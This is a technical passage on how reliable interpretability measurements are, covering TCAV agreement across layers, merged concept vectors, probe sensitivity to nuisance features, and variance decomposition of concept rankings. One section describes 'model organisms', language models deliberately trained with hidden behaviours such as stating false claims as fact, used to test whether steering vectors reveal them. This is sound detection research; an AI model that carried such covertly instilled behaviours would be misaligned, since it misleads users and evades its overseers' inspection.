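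Coin flips would produce a score of at least 0.5 in 29% of cases, so six layers falling on the same side for a single concept is weak evidence of agreement beyond chance. But coin flips would also put 93% of cases at 0.5 or below, and only 14% of the ImageNet cases scored that low, so the layers clearly agreed more than independent guesses would.

The baseline rises when there are fewer layers, to 0.375 for four and 0.5 for two or three, and a single layer always agrees with itself. This may affect the published averages, because some cases in the ImageNet experiment must have used fewer than the eight layers it covered. With eight layers, the lowest possible score above 0 is 0.25, yet an appendix reports that 7 of the 96 cases (7.3%) scored below 0.2, and only 2.1% scored exactly 0. Nicolson and colleagues presumably left out results that were not significant.

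Coin flips are also too weak a baseline, because neighbouring layers process the same photographs and each layer builds on the one before it. Even a meaningless vector could give similar results at several of them. A fairer baseline would use the same random photographs to make random CAVs at every layer, then compute their agreement in the same way. The eight layers were also consecutive and from the later part of the network, so the average of 0.868 is weak evidence about agreement between early and late layers.

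### Averaging over every threshold

The null-based score ignores the size of a difference. If the baseline is 0.50, a TCAV score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that takes size into account. Two layers agree at a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 if their TCAV scores $T_1$ and $T_2$ are both above $\alpha$ or both at or below it. The alternative score is the average agreement over all thresholds.

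The layers agree on a high score whenever $\alpha$ is less than the smaller of the two, and on a low score whenever $\alpha$ is at least as large as the larger one. They disagree only in between. The average is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \text{agree}(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \min(T_1, T_2) + \left(1 - \max(T_1, T_2)\right) = 1 - |T_1 - T_2|$$

So the integral reduces to one minus the absolute difference between the scores. Aslam and colleagues average this over concepts.

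The two agreement scores can point in opposite directions. Suppose the null baseline is 0.7 at both layers:

| TCAV scores at the two layers | Null-based agreement | Threshold-averaged agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The null-based score shows complete disagreement between the layers on the concept with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and complete agreement on the other concept. The threshold-averaged score shows more agreement on the first concept than on the second. The null-based score is better if the researcher wants to know whether a concept raises or lowers the "zebra" output, while the threshold-averaged score is better if she wants to replace one layer's score with another's.

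The threshold-averaged score also needs a baseline. Two unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which gives an agreement of 0.67. If one of them is always 0 or 1, the expected agreement is 0.5. If nearly every concept scores 1 at both layers, agreement will be close to 1 whether or not the layers treat any particular concept alike. Researchers can check for this by pairing each concept's score at one layer with a different concept's score at the other. If agreement stays the same, it isn't specific to the concepts.

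### Agreement with the penultimate layer

Aslam and colleagues wanted to save computing time by replacing TCAV scores at several late layers with the score at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. The output for class $k$ is usually a weighted sum of that layer's activation, $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, so its derivative along a concept vector $v$ is $w_k \cdot v$ for every photograph. A single vector's TCAV score must therefore be 0 or 1, and it can be computed without running the class's photographs through the network. Using the penultimate layer reduced running time by 13% to 32% in one comparison.

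Nicolson and colleagues generally avoided such layers because TCAV depends on derivatives that vary between photographs. Averaging over many vectors again gives scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.6 then means that 60% of the vectors had a positive derivative, not that 60% of the zebra photographs did.

Aslam and colleagues tested 50 combinations of class and concept on four networks, with two ways of finding the vector. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary depends mainly on the examples closest to it. The other, SignalCAV, amounts to a difference of averages. These are the agreements with the penultimate layer, averaged over the three image networks and four image datasets, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet shown separately:

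| Layers before the penultimate one | SignalCAV, average | SVM, average | SignalCAV, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | SVM, ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

For the DenseNet network, the last row comes from one layer further back. Aslam and colleagues conclude that agreement is mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back. With SignalCAV, 38 of the 48 individual results support this, but on ImageNet only 6 of 12 do.

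We learn little about the network from some of the high agreement values. In ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the only operation between the last block and the penultimate layer is an average over positions in the image. Averaging is linear, so the SignalCAV vector at the penultimate layer is the earlier vector after averaging, and the two layers must give the same TCAV score if the researcher uses the same photographs for both. The reported agreements between these layers are 1.00 or just below, as expected. High TCAV scores are also common on CelebA, a dataset of faces. In ResNet-50, for example, "necktie" scored 1.000 for people without blond hair at all five layers with SignalCAV, so perfect agreement could partly reflect scores reaching their maximum.

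With SVMs, agreement between those same two layers ranged from 0.42 to 0.95, although the network only averages there. The low values probably arise because the SVM at the earlier layer uses details of position or noise that the averaging then discards. They can't mean that the network has developed a new aspect of the concept. A similar pattern appeared in RoBERTa, a language model trained to detect toxic comments. Across the five layers tested, agreement was 1.00 with SignalCAV and between 0.44 and 0.70 with SVMs.

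SignalCAV doesn't remove every disagreement. On ImageNet, where the concept was stripes and the classes were animals such as zebras and lions, SVM vectors agreed better at most layers. Aslam and colleagues therefore recommend SVMs for complex datasets like this one. This advice is risky if a classifier is chosen because it gives higher agreement, since that agreement can then no longer serve as a test of the vectors.

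### Merging the vectors into one

Instead of testing whether separately trained vectors agree, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, constructed vectors that do. Their method trains in three stages:

1. A separate autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length and learns to reconstruct them.
2. Another small network brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together across layers and moves them away from vectors trained on random images.
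3. A final network weighs the aligned vectors and merges them into one, the global CAV.

The autoencoders then translate the global CAV back into a vector for each layer, and He and colleagues compute the TCAV scores as usual. On three image classifiers, the scores varied less across layers in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept they report. For the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019 for the concept "dotted" and from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped".

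This agreement isn't independent evidence that the layers share a concept, because the last stage of training penalises disagreement directly. Its loss combines two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\text{Var}(s_1, \ldots, s_L) + \lambda_{\text{cons}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

Here $s_l$ is the TCAV score at layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ grows as the new vectors move away from the aligned originals. He and colleagues varied the weights for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet:

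| $\lambda_{\text{var}} : \lambda_{\text{cons}}$ | Mean TCAV score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, no merging | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| 3:1 (the weights they chose) | 0.699 | 0.042 |

With equal weights, the scores varied almost as much as they had without merging. The large improvement appeared only when the penalty on variation had three times the weight of the other term. When He and colleagues removed the consistency terms, the scores settled at about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly even though the scores contained no information about stripes.

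They also report that merging suppresses irrelevant concepts, but the evidence is mixed. In GoogLeNet, the mean score of "dotted" for "zebra" fell from 0.463 to 0.373. In a version of ResNet-50, however, "zigzagged" ended up with the same mean score as "striped", 0.597, though the two textures look alike.

The loss does not directly optimise for resistance to tampering, so testing that resistance is a more independent check. He et al. altered the "dotted" photographs so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of striped ones. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged vector's score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. But the attack targeted a single layer, which favours a method that combines several, and the merged vector's average score across all layers still rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

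A fairer test of agreement would leave some classes out of training. For example, the penalty could use only zebras. If the merged "striped" vectors also gave steady scores for "tiger", that would be better evidence about the network. The researcher should also check that the scores still differ between relevant and irrelevant concepts.

### A faulty measure or different aspects of a concept

If vectors trained independently for stripes at two different layers disagree, the measure may be faulty, so that at least one vector fails to represent stripes. Alternatively, both vectors may be valid but represent different aspects of stripes, such as fine parallel lines at an early layer and the coat of a striped animal at a late one.

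Nicolson and colleagues favour the explanation that different layers represent different aspects of the same concept, although they describe this as speculation. To support it, they generated images that maximise a layer's activation along a concept vector. For "car", the images from earlier layers contained box-like shapes, while those from later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. This fits other researchers' finding that deeper layers represent more complex features. But the evidence is a visual impression from selected examples, and the boxes might equally mean that the early "car" vector doesn't represent cars.

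The evidence that the measure is sometimes at fault is stronger. One example is the low SVM agreement across a simple averaging step. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) provide another in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. They trained vectors for the same concept 15 times at each layer and measured the cosine similarity between the results. In YOLOv5, a network that locates objects in images, the average similarity was 0.35 at the shallowest layer they tested and 0.71 at the eighth of ten. A similarity of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. When repeated vectors at one layer differ that much, vectors from different layers may well differ too, even if the network represents the concept identically at both layers.

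Mikriukov and colleagues raised the similarity to between 0.86 and 0.98 by averaging activations over image positions before training the vectors. Shallow layers aren't always the least repeatable. In ResNet-50, similarity without averaging was 0.73 at the first layer tested and 0.65 at the last. They also found that gradients, which TCAV relies on, were less stable in shallow layers, and they advise averaging the gradients in those layers over slightly altered copies of each input.

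Noise can't explain all the disagreement either. In the ImageNet experiments with SignalCAV on ResNet-50, the standard deviation of TCAV scores over repeated vectors averaged 0.047, while agreement five layers back was 0.24, an average gap of 0.76. The vectors must differ systematically, which could reflect a real difference in how the layers represent stripes or a bias, such as grass, that affects one layer more than the other. Each explanation is probably right in some cases, so the researcher needs to test the particular disagreement she has found.

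If the gap between the layers' scores is larger than the variation between retrained vectors within each layer, a researcher should try finding the vectors another way, such as with a different classifier. If the gap disappears and the new vectors still separate striped photographs from plain ones, the gap probably came from the measure.

If the gap remains, she can test whether the vectors at the two layers represent different aspects of the concept. She names the aspects in advance, for example fine parallel lines and striped animal coats, and collects new photographs that show one without the other, such as close-ups of striped cloth and distant zebras whose stripes have blurred together. If this explanation is right, the layer 3 vector should pick out the cloth and the layer 9 vector the zebras each time she retrains them. She can also train vectors for "fine parallel lines" alone at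 both layers, using plain cloth as the negative examples. If the original vectors disagreed because they mixed two aspects, these narrower vectors should give more similar TCAV scores. If the vectors don't divide the photographs as she predicted, or the division changes with each retraining, a faulty measure is the better explanation.

Layers can agree about a concept even when the measure is faulty, because the same fault can affect them all. When Nicolson and colleagues applied TCAV to skin cancer, the scores for many medical concepts were consistent across layers, whichever negative images they used. They still concluded that neither choice of negative images produced vectors that could give meaningful scores. With random negative images, the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. Negative images that lacked the feature improved accuracy, but the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular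 and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector.

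## Whether the score means the same for different concepts

A measure that works at every layer for one concept may fail for another. Even if the researcher's probes for "striped" have passed every check so far, she can't assume that the same procedure works for "red", because other properties may accompany red in her examples, and red may be easiest to read at a different layer. Yet a claim such as "the network is more sensitive to stripes than to redness" relies on both scores meaning the same thing.

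### When "red" comes to mean "triangle"

Nicolson and colleagues tested how one concept can contaminate another's vector. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements images, which differed only in how red and triangles went together:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | All combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely | No positive association |
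| One-way | Red objects are always triangles, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| Two-way | Red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | Almost as high as between two "red" vectors |

They also checked how the vectors respond to images. By their definition, the vector $v_{c_1}$ for one concept is entangled with a second concept $c_2$ if

$$a^{+}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} > a^{-}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1}$$

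for every activation $a^{+}_{c_2}$ of an image that shows the second concept and every activation $a^{-}_{c_2}$ of one that doesn't. In the balanced version, images of triangles scored about the same along the "red" vector as random images did. In the other two versions, they tended to score higher.

This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. With balanced training, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but with one-way training, "red" did too.

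Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" was misleading. Their evidence is that the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, and many of those triangles can't have been red. The network therefore doesn't need red to recognise the class, but it could still use red as extra evidence. In the one-way version, anything red and striped is a striped triangle, so a network that treated red as a sign of triangles would make no mistakes. A researcher could settle the question by showing the network a red striped square, which it never saw in training. If the output for "striped triangles" is no higher than it is for a blue striped square, the high TCAV score for "red" was misleading.

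Vectors can also pick up what a concept excludes. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours pointed partly in opposite directions, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". The effect was weaker in a dataset with six colours than in one with three. A simple model predicts this. Suppose the vectors for $k$ colours all have length 1, are equally far apart and add up to zero. Then

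$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\Big\|^2 = k + k(k-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Fully separated colours have a cosine of −0.5 with each other in a dataset of three colours and −0.2 in a dataset of six. A cosine of −0.2 between "red" and "blue" would be full separation with six colours but less than half of that with three, so the same cutoff can't be used for both datasets.

Ordinary photographs also create associations between concepts. In ResNet-50, the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" included "hedge", apparently because many hedge photographs also showed a path or road. "Grass" was among the closest to "field", but grass is part of what makes something a field. The researcher has to decide in advance which associations belong to the concept.

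### Negative examples in a skin-cancer classifier

The negative examples can change a vector's meaning even when the positive ones stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. Probes trained against random images were barely better than chance. Using negative images that lacked the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only accuracy. But it also made opposite concepts similar. The vector for regular vessels now had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with every other concept.

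Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two opposites shared a negative set. A difference of averages, which is simpler than the classifiers they used, shows how. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the average activations for regular and irregular vessels, and $n$ the average for images without visible vessels, all measured from the centre of the activations:

$$v_1 = p_1 - n, \qquad v_2 = p_2 - n$$

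If the three averages have length 1 and are perpendicular, then $v_1 \cdot v_2 = \|n\|^2 = 1$. Each vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the cosine is 0.5 even though the two positive sets have nothing in common. With random negative images, $n$ is close to the centre and the cosine is close to zero. In the real data, both positive sets also show vessels and the shared negative set does not, so both vectors probably point partly towards "visible vessels".

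Irregular features had high TCAV scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, so the scores did not reveal the problem. Nicolson and colleagues found it only when they checked whether the vectors for opposite concepts pointed in different directions.

The same procedure worked better for other concepts in the same network. Probes for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which appear in some of the pictures but are unrelated to the disease, were 80% to 90% accurate. But the largest components of the "dark borders" vector came from the top of the image, so it mostly represented dark borders there. Randomly flipping the example images raised the accuracy but left most of this bias toward the top.

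### Concept groups with predictions attached

The researcher can plan such checks by assembling groups of concepts and writing down how their scores should relate before she computes them:

| Group | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Photographs collected for "striped" and for "stripy" | Scores differ no more than repeats for one concept |
| Opposites | Regular and irregular vessels | Vectors are less similar to each other than to unrelated concepts |
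| Unrelated concepts | Colour and shape in balanced images | Neither vector responds to the other concept |
| Same concept, new format | A story on its own or as a chatbot's reply | Vector and score stay nearly the same |
| Concept and frequent companion | Stripes and grass | Changing only the companion leaves the score alone |

For synonyms, she needs to know how well two vectors for one concept agree. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as formality and casualness. Language models wrote stories for each side of a pair, and the vector was the difference between the average activations. With only eight stories per side, vectors from separate sets of stories had a cosine of just 0.39 to 0.47. They still separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a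 random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.)

A cosine of 0.40 between the vectors for two synonyms could therefore be a good result. As with reliability, she can correct for noise by dividing by the agreement of each vector with an independent repeat, $v_1'$ or $v_2'$:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos(v_1, v_2)}{\sqrt{\cos(v_1, v_1')\,\cos(v_2, v_2')}}$$

Two synonyms with a raw cosine of 0.40 pass if repeats agree at 0.43 for each of them, because the corrected cosine is then 0.93. With 128 stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues found that repeats agreed at 0.91 to 0.93. At that level of agreement, the corrected cosine would be about 0.43, and the synonyms would fail.

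Whether the test with opposites is informative depends on how she builds the vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues used each concept's opposite as its negative set. This removes whatever the two sides share, which is what the vessel vectors needed. But it also makes the vectors for the two sides exact negatives of each other, so the test in the table can't fail. She has to test them on data that wasn't used to build them. When Scherbakov and colleagues left one of their five languages out of the construction, the vectors separated stories in that language with a median AUROC of at least 0.997.

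The choice of opposite also helps define the concept. "Courage" contrasted with cowardice would probably give a different vector from "courage" contrasted with recklessness. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat the pair as the unit of measurement, and a report of a "courage" score should name the opposite.

To test the effect of format, the researchers gave the language model Qwen3-8B the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and the model's own reply. The average cosine between vectors from different formats was 0.92 to 0.97. These cosines correspond to angles of 14 to 23 degrees, while vectors from two halves of the stories were only about 6 degrees apart, so format has a modest effect that sampling noise doesn't explain. The researchers call the vectors almost identical, and the difference is unlikely to matter for telling formal stories from casual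 ones, but it could matter for comparing two similar concepts. A few of the 1,036 pairs may also depend heavily on format without changing the average much.

### Probes that respond to a frequent companion

The last prediction in the table is that a score shouldn't respond when only a frequent companion of the concept changes. Klein tested this prediction in 2026 and calls such a companion a nuisance. Besides the restaurant reviews described earlier, he used three other combinations of concept and nuisance:

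| Texts | Concept | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation, such as "not" |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person, such as "I" |

For each combination, he trained probes on samples of 2,000 texts in which the concept and the nuisance matched 50% (meaning they were unrelated), 70% or 90% of the time. He read two language models at seven layers each and used ten methods to find the vector, which gives 70 ordinary probes per combination and model.

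He then tested the probes on pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models judged the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. His measure of sensitivity is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in score after a nuisance edit}}{\text{average gap in score between the two concept classes}}$$

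A change counts as positive if it follows the association in the training data. A value of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means that editing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept would.

These are the ranges for probes trained at 90% that were statistically as accurate as the best one:

| Concept and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
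| Occupation and gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in every case, so a researcher who accepted any highly accurate probe would get a fairly clean measure of sentiment with respect to negation, but a poor measure of sentiment about service. For one of the most accurate occupation probes, changing a person's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name moved the score by 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. As a control, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 1% to 6% of the gap.

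Accuracy also didn't indicate which probes were cleaner. Among competitive probes trained at 90%, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for one combination and model to +0.38 for another.

Klein attributes most of the sensitivity to the probes' training data, and the results for the two nuisances in the product reviews support this. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. If this natural association were responsible, the probes should have been more sensitive to negation. But when each nuisance matched the sentiment in 90% of the training data, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of this gap was already present when the nuisance and the sentiment were unrelated in training. Relative to that baseline, sensitivity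 rose by 0.11 to 0.16 for the first person and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

Training on unrelated data removed most of the net effect, but it removed less in the restaurant reviews. On Qwen, changing the food comments still typically moved a review's "service" score by 25% of the gap. The net effect was only 7% because some scores moved with the old association and others against it. Klein attributes this partly to the model, whose directions for service and food sentiment are similar (cosines of 0.65 to 0.83).

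Entanglement can therefore come from the probe's examples or from the network. If stripes and grass always occur together in the researcher's photographs, she can collect photographs that show them separately. If the network represents stripes and grass with similar directions, as happened with red and triangles, new photographs may not separate them, and the overlap is a finding about the network.

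Klein also tried two remedies that require labels for the nuisance. One is to choose the probe that does best on cases where concept and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. For the three combinations where the usual choice of probe was sensitive to the nuisance, this lowered $\text{CF}_N$ by 0.02 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. The other is to remove the nuisance's directions before training the probe. For occupation on Qwen, this reduced the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 with equivalent accuracy.

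The exact values depend on the edits, especially for restaurants, where the judges accepted only 41% of them. Qwen probes with near-best accuracy had sensitivities of 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 edits and 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted edits. For the other combinations, the choice of filter made little difference. One of the two judges was the model that wrote most of the other edits. Each test covers only one nuisance, so a probe that ignores food might still respond to review length.

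Klein also studied toxic comments, and one of his results there doesn't depend on edits. He trained probes on data in which toxicity matched mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people 90% of the time, then compared the probes' scores for harmless comments that mentioned these groups with their scores for toxic comments that didn't. More than half the time, the most accurate probes gave the harmless comment the higher toxicity score.

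### Layers that suit one behaviour better than another

The best layer can also differ between concepts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied model organisms, which are language models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test interpretability methods on them. One group of models favoured Italian food in their answers, another brought up submarines in military contexts, and another stated false claims about baking cakes as fact.

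Szablewski and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the original model's average activation from the trained model's. They added this vector while the trained model answered prompts unrelated to the behaviour it had been trained to show. A language model that didn't know the behaviour compared these answers with unsteered ones and guessed what the training had instilled. Another language model rated the guess from 1 to 5. In OLMo2-1B, which has 16 layers, they tried steering at layers 7, 14 and 15. Steering at layer 7 revealed the preference for Italian food considerably better than steering at the later layers, but the later layers were better for submarines.

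The submarine models showed their behaviour in about 80% of relevant test answers, compared with about 12% for the Italian food models. A more frequent behaviour might be easier to detect at every layer, but frequency alone wouldn't change which layer is best. Someone who had studied only the Italian food models might have recommended the middle layer for steering in general, which would have been wrong for the submarine models. The experiment covered too few behaviours, in only one small model, to show which layer would suit a new behaviour.

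The logit lens seemed to show the same reversal. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference in activations and recorded how much probability it gave to words related to the behaviour. For one training method, the results were:

| Behaviour | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Submarines | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.034 |

Applying the judge for each behaviour to models trained for the others gave an estimate of the noise floor. The Italian food result at layer 7 didn't exceed that floor, so it isn't evidence that the lens works better at that layer for this behaviour. Comparing the raw scores alone would have been misleading, because the noise floor differed between behaviours.

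In their main results, Szablewski and colleagues report each model's highest score among the layers they tried. This suits the claim that a method can find the behaviour somewhere in the model, but it doesn't show which layer it was found in. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overestimate the true value. With three equally good layers and independent, normally distributed errors, the maximum is on average about 0.85 standard deviations of error above the true value.

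### Separating concepts, layers and repeats

To find out how much the layer changes the ranking of concepts, the researcher can use a crossed design, in which she scores every concept at every layer several times. She writes the score for concept $c$ at layer $l$ on repeat $r$ as

$$X_{clr} = \mu + C_c + L_l + (CL)_{cl} + E_{clr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $C_c$ is the concept's average over all layers minus $\mu$, and $L_l$ is how much the layer raises or lowers the score for every concept. The interaction $(CL)_{cl}$ is the extra amount for this concept at this layer, and $E_{clr}$ is the error on this repeat.

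Suppose the scores are probe accuracies in percentage points, with these invented variances:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Concept | 9 |
| Layer-by-concept interaction | 12 |
| Repeat error | 5 |

The interaction between concept and layer is larger than the differences between concepts, so the ranking of concepts will often change from layer to layer. If stripes are 3 points easier to read than wheels on average, and the interactions follow a normal distribution, wheels will score higher at about 27% of layers, even with no measurement error.

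The reliability of a ranking now depends on the claim. Suppose she claims only that stripes are easier to read than wheels at layer 6. The interaction at layer 6 is the same on every repeat, so it is part of what she wants to measure and belongs in the numerator:

$$\frac{9 + 12}{9 + 12 + 5} = \frac{21}{26} \approx 0.81$$

If she uses the same scores to claim that stripes are easier to read in this network generally, the interaction counts as error, because another layer would have a different one:

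$$\frac{9}{9 + 12 + 5} = \frac{9}{26} \approx 0.35$$

Both ratios are versions of the ICC. They have the same denominator, the variance between concepts that she would see in single scores at layer 6, and differ only in the share of that variance that supports her claim.

To support the general claim, she can average over four layers with three repeats at each. The average contains four interactions, so their variance falls to $12/4 = 3$. It contains twelve errors, so the error variance falls to $5/12 \approx 0.42$:

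$$\frac{9}{9 + \frac{12}{4} + \frac{5}{4 \times 3}} = \frac{9}{12.42} \approx 0.72$$

She could spend the same twelve measurements per concept in other ways:

| Layers | Repeats per layer | Reliability for those layers only | Reliability for layers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

More repeats at a single layer can't raise the general reliability above $9/21$, or 0.43, because they don't reduce the interaction. A researcher who checks only one layer could therefore see almost perfect repeatability and still have a ranking that is a poor guide to the rankings at other layers.

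The layer effect $L_l$ doesn't appear in any of these denominators. If layer 6 adds 8 points to every concept, it adds them to both stripes and wheels, and the difference between them stays the same:

$$X_{clr} - X_{c'lr'} = (C_c - C_{c'}) + \left[(CL)_{cl} - (CL)_{c'l}\right] + (E_{clr} - E_{c'lr'})$$

The layer effect matters again if she compares stripes at layer 3 with wheels at layer 9, or asks whether a concept's score is above a fixed cutoff such as 80%. If its variance is 10, the general reliability of a single score for these purposes is $9/(9 + 10 + 12 + 5) = 0.25$.

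She can estimate the reliability from her data without calculating each component. With $n_L$ layers and $n_R$ repeats, let $\text{MS}_C$ be $n_L n_R$ times the variance of the concepts' averages. Let $\text{MS}_{CL}$ be $n_R$ times the variance that remains in the concept-by-layer averages after she removes the concept and layer effects. The general reliability is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{MS}_{CL}}{\text{MS}_C}$$

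With the invented variances, these quantities have expected values of $5 + 3 \times 12 = 41$ and $41 + 12 \times 9 = 149$, and $1 - 41/149$ is again about 0.72.

The calculation assumes that the four layers are a fair sample of the layers she wants to describe. Neighbouring layers often resemble each other, so averaging them removes less of the interaction. If the interactions at four neighbouring layers have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 7.5 instead of 3, and the reliability falls to 0.53. She should spread the layers over the depth of the network.

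The errors must also be independent. If she uses the same three sets of photographs at all four layers, an unusual set may shift a concept's scores at every layer. In the worst case, the error variance falls only to $5/3$ and the reliability is 0.66. The estimate from $\text{MS}_C$ would miss this shared error, as happens when she retests a probe on the same photographs.

### One number for all concepts can mislead

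Reliability can differ between groups of concepts in the same experiment. Suppose half the concepts are colours, which behave similarly at all layers, and half are objects, which don't. The variances are invented, and the reliabilities are for four layers with three repeats each:

| Group | Concept variance | Interaction variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 9 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Objects | 9 | 22 | 0.60 |
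| All concepts | 9 | 12 | 0.72 |

The combined figure makes the ranking of colours look worse than it is and the ranking of objects look better.

Combining groups can also inflate the concept variance. If colours are on average 5 points easier to read than objects, that difference alone contributes $2.5^2 = 6.25$ of the total concept variance of 9, leaving 2.75 within each group. With an interaction variance of 12 in both groups, the combined reliability is still 0.72, but within each group it is only

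$$\frac{2.75}{2.75 + 3 + 0.42} \approx 0.45$$

Published scores for SAEs also vary between groups of concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well individual neurons or latents distinguish the concepts in a set. For one unit, let $f_i$ be the distribution of its activations on inputs with concept $i$, out of $k$ concepts. The score is

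$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit responds identically to all the concepts and 1 if its responses never overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues averaged it over all the units in a layer of Gemma-2-2B and in an SAE with about 65,000 latents:

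| Concept set | Model's neurons | SAE latents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.600 | 0.257 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.709 | 0.343 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.446 | 0.124 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.680 | 0.275 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.621 | 0.313 |

The average gain is 0.262, but the gain for emotions is less than half of that. Someone who relied on the average would expect too much from the SAE when studying emotions. The order of the sets also changes, with named entities scoring lowest for neurons but third-highest for latents.

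Some of the gain may come from the scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. A latent that is active only once in the dataset automatically scores 1, and SAEs tend to have many rarely active latents. Since this could affect some concept sets more than others, the researcher should repeat the comparison using only latents that are active often enough to have responded to several concepts.

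Groups of concepts can also differ in how much evidence supports them. Scherbakov and colleagues searched real conversations and web pages for examples of their concepts. With the Qwen models, they verified at least 64 examples for 920 of the 1,036 pairs. Broad contrasts of style had the most examples, while specialised coding concepts and concepts about attacks on a model's safeguards had the fewest. Such concepts may be rare in ordinary text, so a low count doesn't show that their vectors are bad. But it means the successful tests on other concepts provide little assurance about these.

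The researcher should choose her groups before she sees the scores. Otherwise, she could put the failures into one group and report the rest as a success. For each group, she should report the reliability and the number of concepts, because an estimate from five or six concepts can easily be far off.

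## Testing a score where the right answer is known

A probe meant to detect stripes can give repeatable scores that agree across layers and still detect grass, if the striped animals in its training images were standing on grass. More repeats won't reveal the mistake because the researcher doesn't know the correct score, so she needs to test the probe on a case where she does. She can destroy the property the score is supposed to measure and check that the score falls, or build artificial data around a property she chooses and check that the score changes with it.

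### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and computed the maps again. Some methods produced much the same maps, so those maps couldn't have shown what the classifier had learned.

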